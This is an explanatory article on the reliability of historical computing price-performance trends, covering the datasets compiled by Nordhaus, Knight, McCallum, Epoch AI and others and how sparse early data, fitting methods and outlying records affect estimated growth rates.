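# Data coverage and the reliability of historical hardware price-performance trends

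## How a list of old computers becomes a growth rate

The price-performance of computing hardware is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found that the inverse, the price of a unit of computing speed, fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the clerk with pencil and paper in 1850 and the personal computer of 2006. It is harder to determine how fast price-performance grew along the way and whether the pace has changed. The answers depend on lists of machines that economists, engineers, AI researchers and others compiled from technical manuals, trade magazines, benchmark results and shop prices.

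### What one record contains

A usable record lists a machine, a date, a speed and a price. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* has 461 numbered rows of this kind. One lists the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer, at $500,000 in 1979, with a speed of 1.00 MIPS (million machine instructions per second). The VAX is rated at one MIPS by convention. Another row lists the Dell Dimension 4100, a personal computer, at $1,299 in 2001, with a speed of 1,665 MIPS. US consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between those years, so the VAX cost roughly $1.2 million in 2001 dollars. Dividing speed by inflation-adjusted price gives 0.0000008 MIPS per dollar for the VAX and 1.28 for the Dell, an improvement of about 1.6 million times in 22 years.

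People who compile lists of old computers have to choose how to record price and speed. The price may be what a buyer paid, but most customers in the 1960s rented, so Kenneth Knight's lists from that decade, revisited in Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), give the seconds of machine time that a dollar rented. Nordhaus converts a purchase price into an hourly cost by assuming 10 percent real interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $500,000 machine costs $50 an hour before operating expenses. For modern chips, the price can be the release price, which the maker announces at launch, or the street price, at which sellers later offer the chip. The unit of speed also varies. Lists of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems run, use FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers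 with a fractional part. Rows without a price, of which McCallum has many, can't be used in a price-performance trend.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, describes a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a further millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. On a linear chart one metre high, with the machines of 1980 at the top, those of 1940 would sit a thousandth of a millimetre above the bottom, and only the last few years of growth would be visible.

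On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten, or order of magnitude, takes up the same height, whether it runs from 0.001 to 0.01 or from 100 to 1,000. Growth by a constant percentage each year therefore appears as a straight line. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber use this test in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An upward bend means that the growth rate is rising, and Moravec saw one in his own chart.

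The slope of the straight line is the growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year. If g stands for that rate, then:

- tenfold time in years = 1 / g
- doubling time in years = 0.301 / g, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2
- price-performance after one year = 10^g times its starting value

A rate of 0.13 thus means a tenfold increase every 7.7 years, a doubling every 2.3 years, or growth of about 35 percent a year. The research group Epoch AI lists the rate, tenfold time and doubling time together for every trend it compares, which prevents a good deal of confusion.

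Percentages cause most of that confusion, because authors calculate them differently. Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, the slope in natural logarithms. For small numbers these nearly match ordinary percentages, but doubling every year is 100 percent growth in ordinary terms and only 69 percent in his. His earlier paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), put the growth of computer power from 1940 to 2001 at 55 percent a year. That means a tenfold increase every 5.3 years if the figure is an ordinary percentage, or every 4.2 years if it is a logarithmic rate. The percentage fall in price also differs from the percentage rise in price-performance. When the price of a unit of speed drops 17 percent a year, price-performance rises by 20 percent, since 1 divided by 0.83 is about 1.20.

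Orders of magnitude per year avoid both problems, and they also subtract cleanly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that among each year's top NVIDIA chips, speed on 16-bit numbers grew 68.7 percent a year while the release price grew 22.7 percent. In orders of magnitude those rates are 0.227 and 0.089. The difference, 0.138, is the growth rate of speed per dollar, a tenfold time of 7.2 years. (They work in nominal dollars, so inflation is still in that figure.)

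### Fitting the line

A trend has to average over large differences between machines, because a growth rate calculated from only two records can be absurd. McCallum's first two rows are the Harvard Mark I of 1944 and the ENIAC of 1945, and between them speed per dollar rises about 165-fold in a single year. Machines from the same year also differ widely. In 1975 the Altair 8800, a $395 kit, offered about 43 times as much speed per dollar as a $900,000 DEC PDP-10.

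The usual method is the least-squares line. It assumes that

log₁₀(price-performance) = a + g × year + error

and picks the a and g that make the sum of the squared errors, the vertical distances between the points and the line, as small as possible. The formula for the slope is

g = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the date of machine i, yᵢ is the logarithm of its price-performance, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. Five small computers from McCallum's list are enough to show the arithmetic, with prices converted by the US consumer price index.

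| Machine | Year | Price, 2001 dollars | MIPS | Log₁₀ of MIPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altair 8800 | 1975 | 1,300 | 0.028 | −4.67 |
| Osborne-1 | 1981 | 3,500 | 0.057 | −4.79 |
| Dell XPS-P133c | 1995 | 3,140 | 140 | −1.35 |
| Dell XPS D266 | 1997 | 2,760 | 354 | −0.89 |
| Dell Dimension 4100 | 2001 | 1,299 | 1,665 | 0.11 |

The average date is 1989.8. The numerator is 99.0 and the denominator is 500.8, so g is 0.198 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate, speed per dollar grows 58 percent a year, or tenfold every 5.1 years. The fit is loose, with the Osborne delivering less than a fifth of the speed per dollar that the line predicts for 1981. McCallum marks the speeds of both the Osborne and the Altair as estimates.

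### How uncertain the slope is

A different handful of machines on the list would have given a somewhat different slope. The standard error is the typical size of this variation across many such lists, estimated from the one list that exists. For the five computers, it is 0.025.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a rule that would capture the true slope in 95 of 100 such lists. With hundreds of machines, it extends about two standard errors to either side. With five, it extends 3.2, because so few points give a poor estimate of the scatter. The interval here runs from 0.119 to 0.276, so the tenfold time could be anything from 3.6 to 8.4 years. That range is lopsided around the estimate of 5.1 years because the tenfold time is the inverse of the rate. Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time of GPUs common in machine learning is also lopsided, running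 from 1.54 to 3.13 years around an estimate of 2.07. Del Sozzo and colleagues report 90 percent intervals, which are narrower than 95 percent intervals from the same data.

To estimate sampling error, the bootstrap draws a new list at random from the old one, putting each machine back after drawing it, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the line, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the slopes as the interval. One draw from the five computers could contain the Altair twice and no Osborne, which gives a slope of 0.177. A draw with the Osborne twice and no Altair gives 0.245. This change in early machines shortens the tenfold time from 5.7 years to 4.1.

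All of this holds only if the model is right. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) lists the four assumptions behind ordinary least squares: the true trend is a straight line, each machine's error is independent of the others, the scatter is equally wide at all dates, and the errors are normally distributed. A confidence interval does not account for a wrong price, a poor speed rating or a list that leaves out the best machines.

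### The compilers

Knight published his lists in the magazine *Datamation* to test a rule of the time that a computer's speed rises with the square of its cost. Moravec is a roboticist and Nordhaus is an economist. In 2006, Koh and Magee collected long data series on several information technologies. According to Nagy and colleagues, Koh and Magee's analysis keeps only machines that outperformed all earlier ones. Muehlhauser and Rieber added newer processors to that collection in 2014.

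*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, compares several of these efforts. One is by Sandberg and Bostrom, who fitted trends in 2008 for a study of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in software. AI Impacts later compiled its own list of GPUs for *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Many of the lists borrow records from older ones, so the table below has fewer independent sources than rows.

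| Compiler | Years covered | Machines | Speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1944–1967 | 225, then 63 more | Typical scientific or commercial operations per second |
| Moravec | 1900–1997 | 150 | MIPS |
| McCallum | 1944–2003 | 461 rows, many without a price | MIPS, with the VAX 11/780 at 1 |
| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | 253, of which 235 in the regression | Computations per second, with a human clerk at 1 |
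| Koh and Magee | 1890s to early 2000s | Record-setters only | MIPS |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s to early 2000s | Hundreds, from McCallum | MIPS and FLOP/s |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, for MIRI | 1890s to 2014 | Koh and Magee's, plus newer processors | MIPS |
| AI Impacts | 2007–2020 | 352 GPUs with street prices, plus a release-price list | FLOP/s, 32-bit and 16-bit |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | FLOP/s, mainly 32-bit |
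| Del Sozzo and colleagues, MIT FutureTech | 2006–2025 | 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | FLOP/s, 16-, 32- and 64-bit |

The bit counts give the length of the numbers a chip operates on. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process them faster.

### Tenfold times from 4 to 17 years

These lists have produced different growth rates. In the next table, "multiply-add" means multiplying two numbers and adding a third in one step. Newer GPUs have special circuits for this operation.

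| Estimate | Period | Tenfold time, years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-add, release prices | 2014–2020 | about 4 | – |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-add, street prices | 2015–2020 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | – |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | 1940s to early 2000s | 5.6 | 5.3–5.9 |
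| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s | 1940s to early 2000s | 7.7 | 6.5–9.2 |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit, GPUs | 2006–2021 | 8.2 | 7.45–9.04 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit, street prices | 2015–2020 | 10 | 8.8–11 |
| AI Impacts, 32-bit, street prices | 2011–2020 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 |

Differences in the growth rate compound over time. A tenfold time of 4 years multiplies price-performance by 100,000 over twenty years, while a tenfold time of 17 years multiplies it by 15. This matters to AI forecasters because the price of a future training run depends on how much arithmetic a dollar will buy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed a doubling time of about 2.5 years, and a forecaster who chose another row of the table would expect the same run to become affordable at a very different date.

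Some spread is expected because the estimates cover different decades and different kinds of arithmetic. But Sandberg and Bostrom drew both of their rates from McCallum's list, and the intervals for those rates do not overlap. AI Impacts and Epoch AI both measured 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs over largely the same years, yet one estimate of the time for a tenfold improvement is twice the other, and their intervals are far apart. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that when two intervals do not overlap, the rates differ by more than sampling error would explain.

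## Which periods are well recorded and which are not

The lists behind these estimates have many machines in some decades and hardly any in others. Nordhaus's list grew from 107 devices in a 2001 draft to 187 in a 2002 draft and 253 in the published paper. The counts by decade below come from the 2002 draft, which prints every machine with its date. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* is a spreadsheet copy of Nordhaus's appendix, but it comes with a warning that the figures appear to be orders of magnitude away from those in other sources, and that nobody at AI Impacts has looked into why.

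*Changes in computer performance* (Knight, 1966) lists 225 American computers from 1944 to 1963. The table shows Knight's list and McCallum's next to Nordhaus's. McCallum's counts include machines without a price.

| Period | Nordhaus, 2002 draft | McCallum | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 5 | – | – |
| 1900s | 4 | – | – |
| 1910s | 3 | – | – |
| 1920s | 3 | – | – |
| 1930s | 5 | – | – |
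| 1940s | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 1950s | 20 | 24 | 129 |
| 1960s | 20 | 39 | 88 (to 1963) |
| 1970s | 29 | 47 | – |
| 1980 onwards | 84 (to 2002) | 349 (to 2003) | – |

A period can have few price-performance data points for three reasons, all of which occurred at different dates. Few machines may have existed, in which case even a short list may be nearly complete. Manufacturers may have sold many machines, but few of their speeds were recorded, so the trend depends on those few. Or the records may give a machine's speed but not its price.

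### Before 1890, few machines existed

Nordhaus estimates that inventors and workshops had produced 110 calculating machines by 1850 and 690 by 1880. The arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820, was the first to sell in any number. It was as big as an upright piano, and its main users were insurance companies and scientists. These production figures are shaky, because Nordhaus also cites records of 500 arithmometers by 1865, but his table has only 330 machines of all kinds by 1870.

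Fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the calculator industry arose in the 1870s, and people did most calculations by hand. The 2002 draft includes only two machines from before 1890, a difference engine of 1857 and the first Odhner calculator of 1874, but a complete sample would not be much larger. A clerk with pencil and paper is a fair starting point for the trend.

### From 1890 to 1940, few people measured them

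Nordhaus estimates that production then grew from 6,700 machines in the 1890s to 120,000 in the 1900s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The 2002 draft has seven entries for the 1900s and 1910s, when manufacturers built about 900,000 machines. The share of models covered is larger than the share of machines, because one model could sell in the thousands. Nordhaus remarks that studies comparing different devices are rare.

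With the help of Eric Weese at Yale, Nordhaus searched company handbooks, exhibition catalogues and histories of the industry. By the 2001 draft, they had verified the data for 10 of the 18 machines from before 1943. By 2007 they had 32 technologies from before 1940, and Nordhaus considered the data on both performance and price reasonably reliable for 12 of them. He describes all the estimates before 1945 as "subject to large errors".

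The period from 1908 to 1932 is the most poorly recorded. The draft has six machines for those 25 years, and Nordhaus took the speeds of five of them, including all three from the 1920s, unchanged from Moravec's earlier list. Yet Nordhaus had set out to check Moravec's data because they were poorly documented and some were wrong.

### How Nordhaus reconstructed the early speeds

Nordhaus needed to know how quickly a person adds to compare clerks with computers. In a test published in 1909 by the adding-machine company Burroughs, a clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to write down and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. This is a single comparison from a company with an interest in the result. Nordhaus combined it with Moravec's estimates and some tests of his own.

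In 2002 he put the time a standard clerk needs at 10 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and two minutes to multiply them. In 2007 he lowered these times to 7 seconds and 80 seconds. The revised clerk is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, so, other things equal, every improvement over manual calculation shrinks by the same factor.

The evidence for the abacus comes from a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan and an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. In the addition rounds, each with 50 numbers of three to six digits, the champion took 75 seconds on average and the calculator operator took 120. The champion won four of the five events. From this, Nordhaus estimates that an abacus used by a champion is about 4.5 times as fast as manual calculation. But the rating depends mostly on the user, since the lowest grade of Japanese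 abacus licence in the 1950s required a speed only about 10 percent above manual.

Nordhaus notes that the Tokyo and Burroughs tests involved about the same number of digits. If so, the Army's expert with an electric calculator in 1946 was slower (120 seconds) than the Burroughs clerk in 1909 (90 seconds). Comparisons between such tests are therefore not very reliable.

Other machines needed further assumptions. Many could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumes that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. To multiply 386 by 47, for example, an operator could add 386 seven times, shift one column and add it four more times. For machines that work by counting upwards, he assumes a memory of one number. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census, could only count cards. The figure for its speed comes from an official test in 1889, when it processed 10,491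 punched cards in five and a half hours, or 0.53 cards per second.

The speed for the Victor Model 110, an adding machine from 1919, comes from a 1940 trade guide that gives only two speeds, one for each broad class of adding machine. Nordhaus used the speed for the Victor's class, which works out to 0.3 additions per second. His draft lists the same speed for a Burroughs from 1905 and a Marchant from 1935. If manufacturers made their machines somewhat faster in those thirty years, data this coarse could easily fail to show it.

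Estimates for early machines depend on so many choices that those for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. That is large compared with the progress of the period, since Nordhaus puts the whole gain from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten.

### In the 1940s, many machines had no price

The number of recorded machines rises in the 1940s, but most of them were one-off research or military projects with a budget instead of a price. The notes to the 2002 draft show how Nordhaus and Weese coped:

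- **Zuse Z1 (1938).** Nobody knows what this German machine cost, so the draft uses the cost of rebuilding it, in 1989 marks.
- **Harvard Mark I (1944).** One historian gives $200,000 and another $500,000. A third describes a ceiling of $100,000 and a final cost several times higher. The draft uses $200,000.
- **EDSAC (1949).** The cost of this Cambridge University computer lay somewhere between £2,500 and $1 million, which is roughly a hundredfold range. The draft uses Moravec's figure of $100,000.

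Some prices also leave out labour. Konrad Zuse built the Z3 himself, and the $8,000 price of Japan's 1956 ETL Mark III covers only the components, because the researchers were already on the payroll. Such machines look like better value than commercial computers whose prices included engineers' wages.

### From 1944 to 1967, the Army and Knight kept count

The records improve greatly once an electronic computer industry exists to survey. For 1945 to 1961, Nordhaus relied mainly on surveys that Martin Weik wrote for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, including the 1955 and 1961 editions. The surveys, which Nordhaus calls exhaustive, cover speeds, costs, and the number of employees each machine needed to run around the clock. For example, Weik reports that the Army spent $486,804.22 on the ENIAC.

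Knight searched the computing literature for every general-purpose computer introduced in the United States up to 1963. He left out special-purpose machines because his formula for computing speed did not fit them. A single model could come in several hundred versions with different memory, input and output equipment, so he rated one typical version of each model. He dated each machine by its delivery to the first user. A second article added 63 computers from 1963 to 1967.

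The 1950s are better covered than any other period before the 1980s. Knight lists 129 machines for the decade, more than five times as many as McCallum and more than six times as many as Nordhaus's draft.

There are still gaps, because both Knight and Weik surveyed American machines. *The BIG LIST of Computers Models Throughout History (1946-2002)*, an online catalogue, has 17 entries up to 1949 and marks nine of them as missing from Knight's list. These nine include Zuse's machines in Germany and the early computers at Manchester and Cambridge. They also include Britain's code-breaking Colossus, which no survey in the 1960s could have covered because the government was still keeping it secret.

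A well-covered period can also contain bad prices. For the CDC 6600, a 1964 supercomputer, Knight and McCallum give $1 million, Weik gives $7 million to $8 million, and Nordhaus used $7.5 million. The higher prices are seven to eight times the lower one, a wider gap than the factor of three that Nordhaus reports for the speeds of early calculators.

Knight's rental costs are also hard to check because, as Shape of Code points out, he never says where he got them. Customers and salesmen could have given him quite different figures.

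### After 1967, McCallum's list takes over

McCallum's list is the usual source for later decades, but its early part mostly repeats Knight's data. Of the 50 rows up to 1963, 46 cite Knight.

Many of the early prices are calculated from rents. McCallum lists the UNIVAC I at a monthly rent of $25,000 and a price of $900,000, which is exactly 36 months' rent. The price of the Harvard Mark I, $442,686, also follows from a rental rate, although IBM built only one, for Harvard. Knight gave the machine a rate of 50.94 seconds per dollar. Thirty-six months of 174 hours contain 22,550,400 seconds, and dividing by 50.94 gives $442,686. The same calculation reproduces McCallum's prices for the IBM 701 and 702, so the prices of these three machines are not an independent check on Knight's.

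Knight's second list ends in 1967, just as McCallum's becomes very sparse. McCallum's list has five machines from 1967 to 1970, and none from 1970 itself. All five have a recorded speed, but only one, the DEC PDP-10, has a price ($500,000). The list therefore provides almost no evidence about whether progress slowed around 1970.

Of the 112 rows up to 1979, 13 have a speed but no price. All 13 date from 1966 or later, and 11 are IBM machines. One reason for the missing prices is that McCallum combined separate sources for speed and price. Several of the 13 speeds come from a 1980 article by Edward Lias, and the price column stayed blank where no other source gave a price. The same problem now affects data on AI chips, whose speeds are much easier to find than their prices.

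The list is also narrow. Of its 47 machines from the 1970s, IBM made 25 and DEC made 14. Another six are IBM-compatible mainframes by Amdahl and NAS, and the remaining two are the Altair 8800 and the Cray-1. The Apple II, the TRS-80 and the Commodore PET, home computers from 1977, are missing, though all three are in Nordhaus's draft.

*Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes additional data: 120 rows for the late 1960s and 1970s, Lias's speeds for 237 systems, and a study by Ein-Dor and Feldmesser of 209 systems introduced between 1981 and 1984. A compiler could therefore fill at least some of the gaps for the 1970s from existing publications, whereas filling those for the 1920s would require finding new documents.

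The counts are high from 1980 on, but they still depend on the habits of the people who compiled them. Three quarters of McCallum's rows are from after 1980. Nordhaus's draft has 31 machines for the 1980s, 39 for 1990 to 1994, and only 14 for the next eight years. He took the speeds of 31 of those 39 machines from Moravec, whose list stops in 1997. From 1998 to 2002 the draft has one computer per year, all of them Dells.

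### Famous machines survive in the record

People who compile lists decades later tend to find the machines that others have written about. The notes to a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, cite online computer museums, chronologies of computing and Moravec's list. Nordhaus's draft has seven machines by Konrad Zuse, about as many as it has for all of 1900 to 1919. Zuse is well represented partly because he was an important pioneer and partly because his son Horst wrote several of the articles Nordhaus cites.

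Records that favor famous machines could bias a trend in either direction. Some machines are famous because they were unusually fast for their price, which makes the typical machine of the time look better than it was. Others are famous for being first, and first machines are often expensive and slow. A steady bias would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The growth rate is wrong only if the bias changes over time, for example if early records contain mostly outstanding machines and later ones also include ordinary machines.

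None of these compilers has measured the effect. Knight's list allows a rough check, because it is much fuller than McCallum's for the same years. Knight lists 19 machines for 1953, of which McCallum kept three: the IBM 701, the UNIVAC 1103 and Whirlwind II. Multiplying Knight's scientific operations per second by his seconds per dollar gives a median of about 18,200 operations per dollar for those three and about 3,300 for the 16 that McCallum left out. The three machines McCallum kept were therefore 5.5 times better value for scientific work, and about 2.6 times better on Knight's measure for commercial work.

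Three machines from one year are not much evidence, and two of the omitted computers, the Oracle and the UNIVAC 1102, were better value than any of the three that McCallum kept. But if the 5.5-fold advantage was typical of the 1950s and had vanished by 2003, the early end of the trend would be 0.74 orders of magnitude too high, and the growth rate over fifty years would be about 0.015 orders of magnitude per year too low. Sandberg and Bostrom's rate from McCallum's list is about 0.18, so the error would be around 8 percent. If the same advantage disappeared within a single decade, the error for that decade would be five times as large, enough to look like a real slowdown.

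## How the dates of the observations set the precision of a growth rate

The standard error of a fitted slope depends on the number of machines, how widely they scatter around the line, and how far apart their dates are. Two computers forty years apart give at least a rough growth rate, but 500 computers that all date from 1985 give none. A gap in the record can therefore reduce precision greatly or hardly at all, depending on where it falls.

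### The formula for the standard error

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum. Each machine's logarithm counts in proportion to the distance of its date from the average date, so machines at either end of the list count most and those in the middle hardly count. If eᵢ is the vertical distance of machine i from the true line, the error in the fitted slope is

error in g = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

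Suppose that the errors are independent of each other and all have the same standard deviation σ, the scatter. (Errors in real lists are often correlated, which usually makes the true uncertainty larger.) The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of the slope is

σ² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² / [Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]² = σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The standard error is the square root of this:

standard error of g = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

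σ is unknown, so it is usually estimated by summing the squared vertical distances from the fitted line, dividing by n − 2, and taking the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit chooses two quantities, a and g, to bring the line as close to the points as possible, which makes the distances smaller than they would be from the true line. For the five small computers from McCallum's list, the estimate of σ is 0.55 orders of magnitude, and the squared distances of the dates from their mean sum to 500.8, whose square root is 22.4. Dividing 0.55 by 22.4 gives the standard error of 0.025.

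The standard error of the growth rate also equals σ / (spread × √n), where the spread is the standard deviation of the dates. Halving the standard error takes four times as many machines over the same years, or the same number of machines over twice as many years.

With one machine a year, a longer record gives a more precise growth rate because it has more observations and a wider spread of dates. The standard error of the rate is 0.110 times the scatter after 10 years, 0.039 times after 20 and 0.014 times after 40. If machines typically lie a factor of two from the trend line (a scatter of 0.3 in log10 units) and the fitted rate is 0.15 per year, ten years of data give a 95 percent interval of 4.4 to 13.6 years for the time a tenfold improvement takes. Twenty years of data narrow the interval to 5.7 to 8.0 years.

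### Adding one machine from 1950

In a list of 20 machines, one for each year from 1995 to 2014, the average date is 2004.5, the summed squared distance from it is 665, and the standard error of the growth rate is 0.039 times the scatter. Adding a single machine from 1950 moves the average date to 2001.9, raises the summed squared distance to 3,494, and lowers the standard error to 0.017 times the scatter. Getting the same improvement from machines dated 1995 to 2014 would take about 85 more of them.

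The price of this improvement is that the slope now depends heavily on one record. The leverage of a machine measures this dependence:

leverage of machine i = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

If a machine's recorded price-performance rises by one order of magnitude, the fitted line at its date rises by a fraction of an order of magnitude, called the machine's leverage. The leverages always add up to 2, so the average for 21 machines is 2/21, or a little under 10 percent. The 1950 machine has a leverage of 82 percent, and each of the others has between 5 and 9 percent.

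If the price of the 1950 machine is wrong by a factor of ten, the slope changes by 51.9 / 3,494, or 0.015 orders of magnitude per year. With a true rate of 0.15, the estimated tenfold time would be 6.1 or 7.4 years instead of 6.7, depending on the direction of the error. Errors of this size happen, as the conflicting prices of the CDC 6600 and the EDSAC show.

Such a mistake is also hard to spot. The line shifts by 82 percent of the error, so a tenfold mistake moves the point only 0.18 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, further from the line. The same mistake in the price of a machine from 2004 would move that machine almost a full order of magnitude further from the line, and anyone who plotted the data would notice it.

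The next table adds one machine from other years to the same 20. The last column assumes a scatter of 0.3.

| Year of added machine | Standard error, times the scatter | Leverage of added machine | Change in slope from a tenfold price error | The same change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | – | – | – |
| 2004 | 0.039 | 5% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1985 | 0.031 | 38% | 0.018 | 1.9 |
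| 1970 | 0.024 | 65% | 0.018 | 2.6 |
| 1950 | 0.017 | 82% | 0.015 | 2.9 |
| 1900 | 0.010 | 94% | 0.009 | 3.2 |

An error in the price of an added machine shifts the estimated slope most when the machine dates from the late 1970s. The shift is smaller for older machines, but the standard error shrinks faster, so the shift grows relative to the standard error. If the machine dates from 1900, a tenfold price error puts the true rate more than three standard errors from the estimate.

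### Why the narrower interval needs a single straight line

Including the 1950 machine improves the estimated growth rate for 1995 to 2014 only if price-performance grew at the same rate from 1950 to 1995. The slope fitted to all 21 machines is a weighted average of two slopes. The slope through the 20 later machines has a weight of 19 percent, and the slope from the 1950 machine to the centre of the later group has a weight of 81 percent. Most of the estimate therefore reflects growth before 1995, a period for which the list has only one machine.

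A modest change in the growth rate can put the current rate outside the 95 percent interval. If the true rate is 0.17 until 1995 and 0.20 afterwards, with a scatter of 0.3, the 21 machines give a slope of about 0.180 and an interval of roughly 0.168 to 0.192. The 20 later machines alone would give a wider interval, about 0.024 on either side, but it would be centred on 0.20.

Such a break is hard to detect from the data. Extending the line fitted to the 20 later machines back to 1950 gives a prediction with a 95 percent margin of 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 30, in each direction. A rate of 0.17 instead of 0.20 shifts the 1950 machine by only 1.35 orders of magnitude, so a compiler who tested whether that machine lay on the line would usually conclude that it did.

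The MIPS data that Sandberg and Bostrom analysed for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute show a much larger break. A single line fitted to the full period gave their interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for tenfold growth. They also fitted lines to 20-year stretches, and those times clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, all outside that interval. The interval describes the long-run average well enough, but it is a poor guide to growth in any particular decade, so Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly used the range from 3.5 to 8.7 years for their forecasts.

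The risk is greatest for lists that reach back before electronic computers. In Nordhaus's 2002 draft, 20 of the 187 machines (11 percent) date from before 1940, but they account for about 60 percent of the summed squared distance. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted an earlier version of Nordhaus's data and found a sharp break around 1940, with almost no growth before then and a tenfold gain every 5.6 years after. A single line fitted to the whole list would therefore get most of its apparent precision from the period before 1940, when price-performance followed a very different trend.

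### Testing the formula on GPUs

Epoch AI's study of GPUs provides a test because it reports the same calculation for four samples of different sizes. The full sample has 470 GPUs. Of these, 91 have a recorded speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and 26 are models that researchers commonly used for machine learning. The fourth sample is the 57 top GPUs, those with the best price-performance in each month. If every sample had the same scatter and spread of dates, the width of the interval would depend only on the square root of the number of GPUs.

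| Sample | GPUs | Growth rate | 95% interval | Width relative to the full sample | Width by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 470 | 0.122 | 0.111–0.134 | 1 | 1 |
| 16-bit speeds | 91 | 0.131 | 0.083–0.179 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Machine learning | 26 | 0.146 | 0.096–0.195 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Top GPUs | 57 | 0.102 | 0.085–0.118 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The machine-learning sample fits the rule almost exactly, but partly by luck. Epoch AI also fitted trends to speed without dividing by price, and the interval for the same 26 chips was then only 2.7 times as wide as for the 470. The dates are identical in both calculations, so the difference must come from the scatter. This is probably because researchers mostly bought fast chips, whose speeds lie close to a common line but whose prices ranged from those of gaming cards to those of datacenter products.

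For 16-bit speeds, the interval is nearly twice as wide as the rule predicts. Makers began publishing these speeds late, so the 91 chips cover fewer years. AI Impacts' 16-bit series start in 2014 and 2015, whereas Epoch AI's full sample starts in 2006. If the scatter is equal, the dates of the 91 chips would have to be a little over half as spread out as those of the full sample to explain the wider interval. This is like covering eight years instead of fifteen, which is plausible. In that case, 91 chips from a short period give about as wide an interval as 26 from a longer one.

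Epoch AI concludes that 16-bit and 32-bit price-performance probably improve at similar rates, because the two slopes do not differ significantly. This is weak evidence of similarity, because the interval for the 16-bit trend runs from a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years to one every 12 years. Within that interval, 16-bit price-performance could be growing almost 50% faster than 32-bit, or a third more slowly.

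The top GPUs depart from the rule in the other direction, with an interval half as wide as predicted. Picking the best chip of each month removes the ordinary and overpriced ones, so the remaining 57 lie much closer to a line. If their dates are about as spread out as the full sample's, their scatter is about half as large. The narrow interval results from this selection and applies only to the best chips.

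The formula can also give the number of chips a comparison needs. GPUs used in machine learning improved by 0.146 orders of magnitude per year, against 0.122 for the full sample, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. It would take around 145 machine-learning GPUs, with the same scatter and dates, to make this difference of 0.024 significant. Epoch AI searched 75 papers on milestone models and found only 42 different GPUs in use. Prices for all 42 would narrow the interval by about a fifth, which is not enough to settle whether the two rates differ.

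### The conflict over FLOP/s per dollar

Sparse early data also explain why AI Impacts' 2015 survey reports two very different long-run growth rates for FLOP/s per dollar. One comes from the March 2015 version of Wikipedia's article on FLOPS, which has a table of the cost of a billion FLOP/s at various dates. That cost fell by 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years, or tenfold every 3.9 years. The other comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who found a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2. They used speeds on LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations.

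The conflict is mainly over the years before 1997. In the Wikipedia table, the gain from 1997 to 2015 is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which leaves 8.3 for the 36 years from 1961 to 1997. A tenfold gain every 7.7 years would give 4.7 orders of magnitude over those 36 years, and even the fast end of Sandberg and Bostrom's interval gives only 5.5. The difference between 8.3 and 4.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 4,000.

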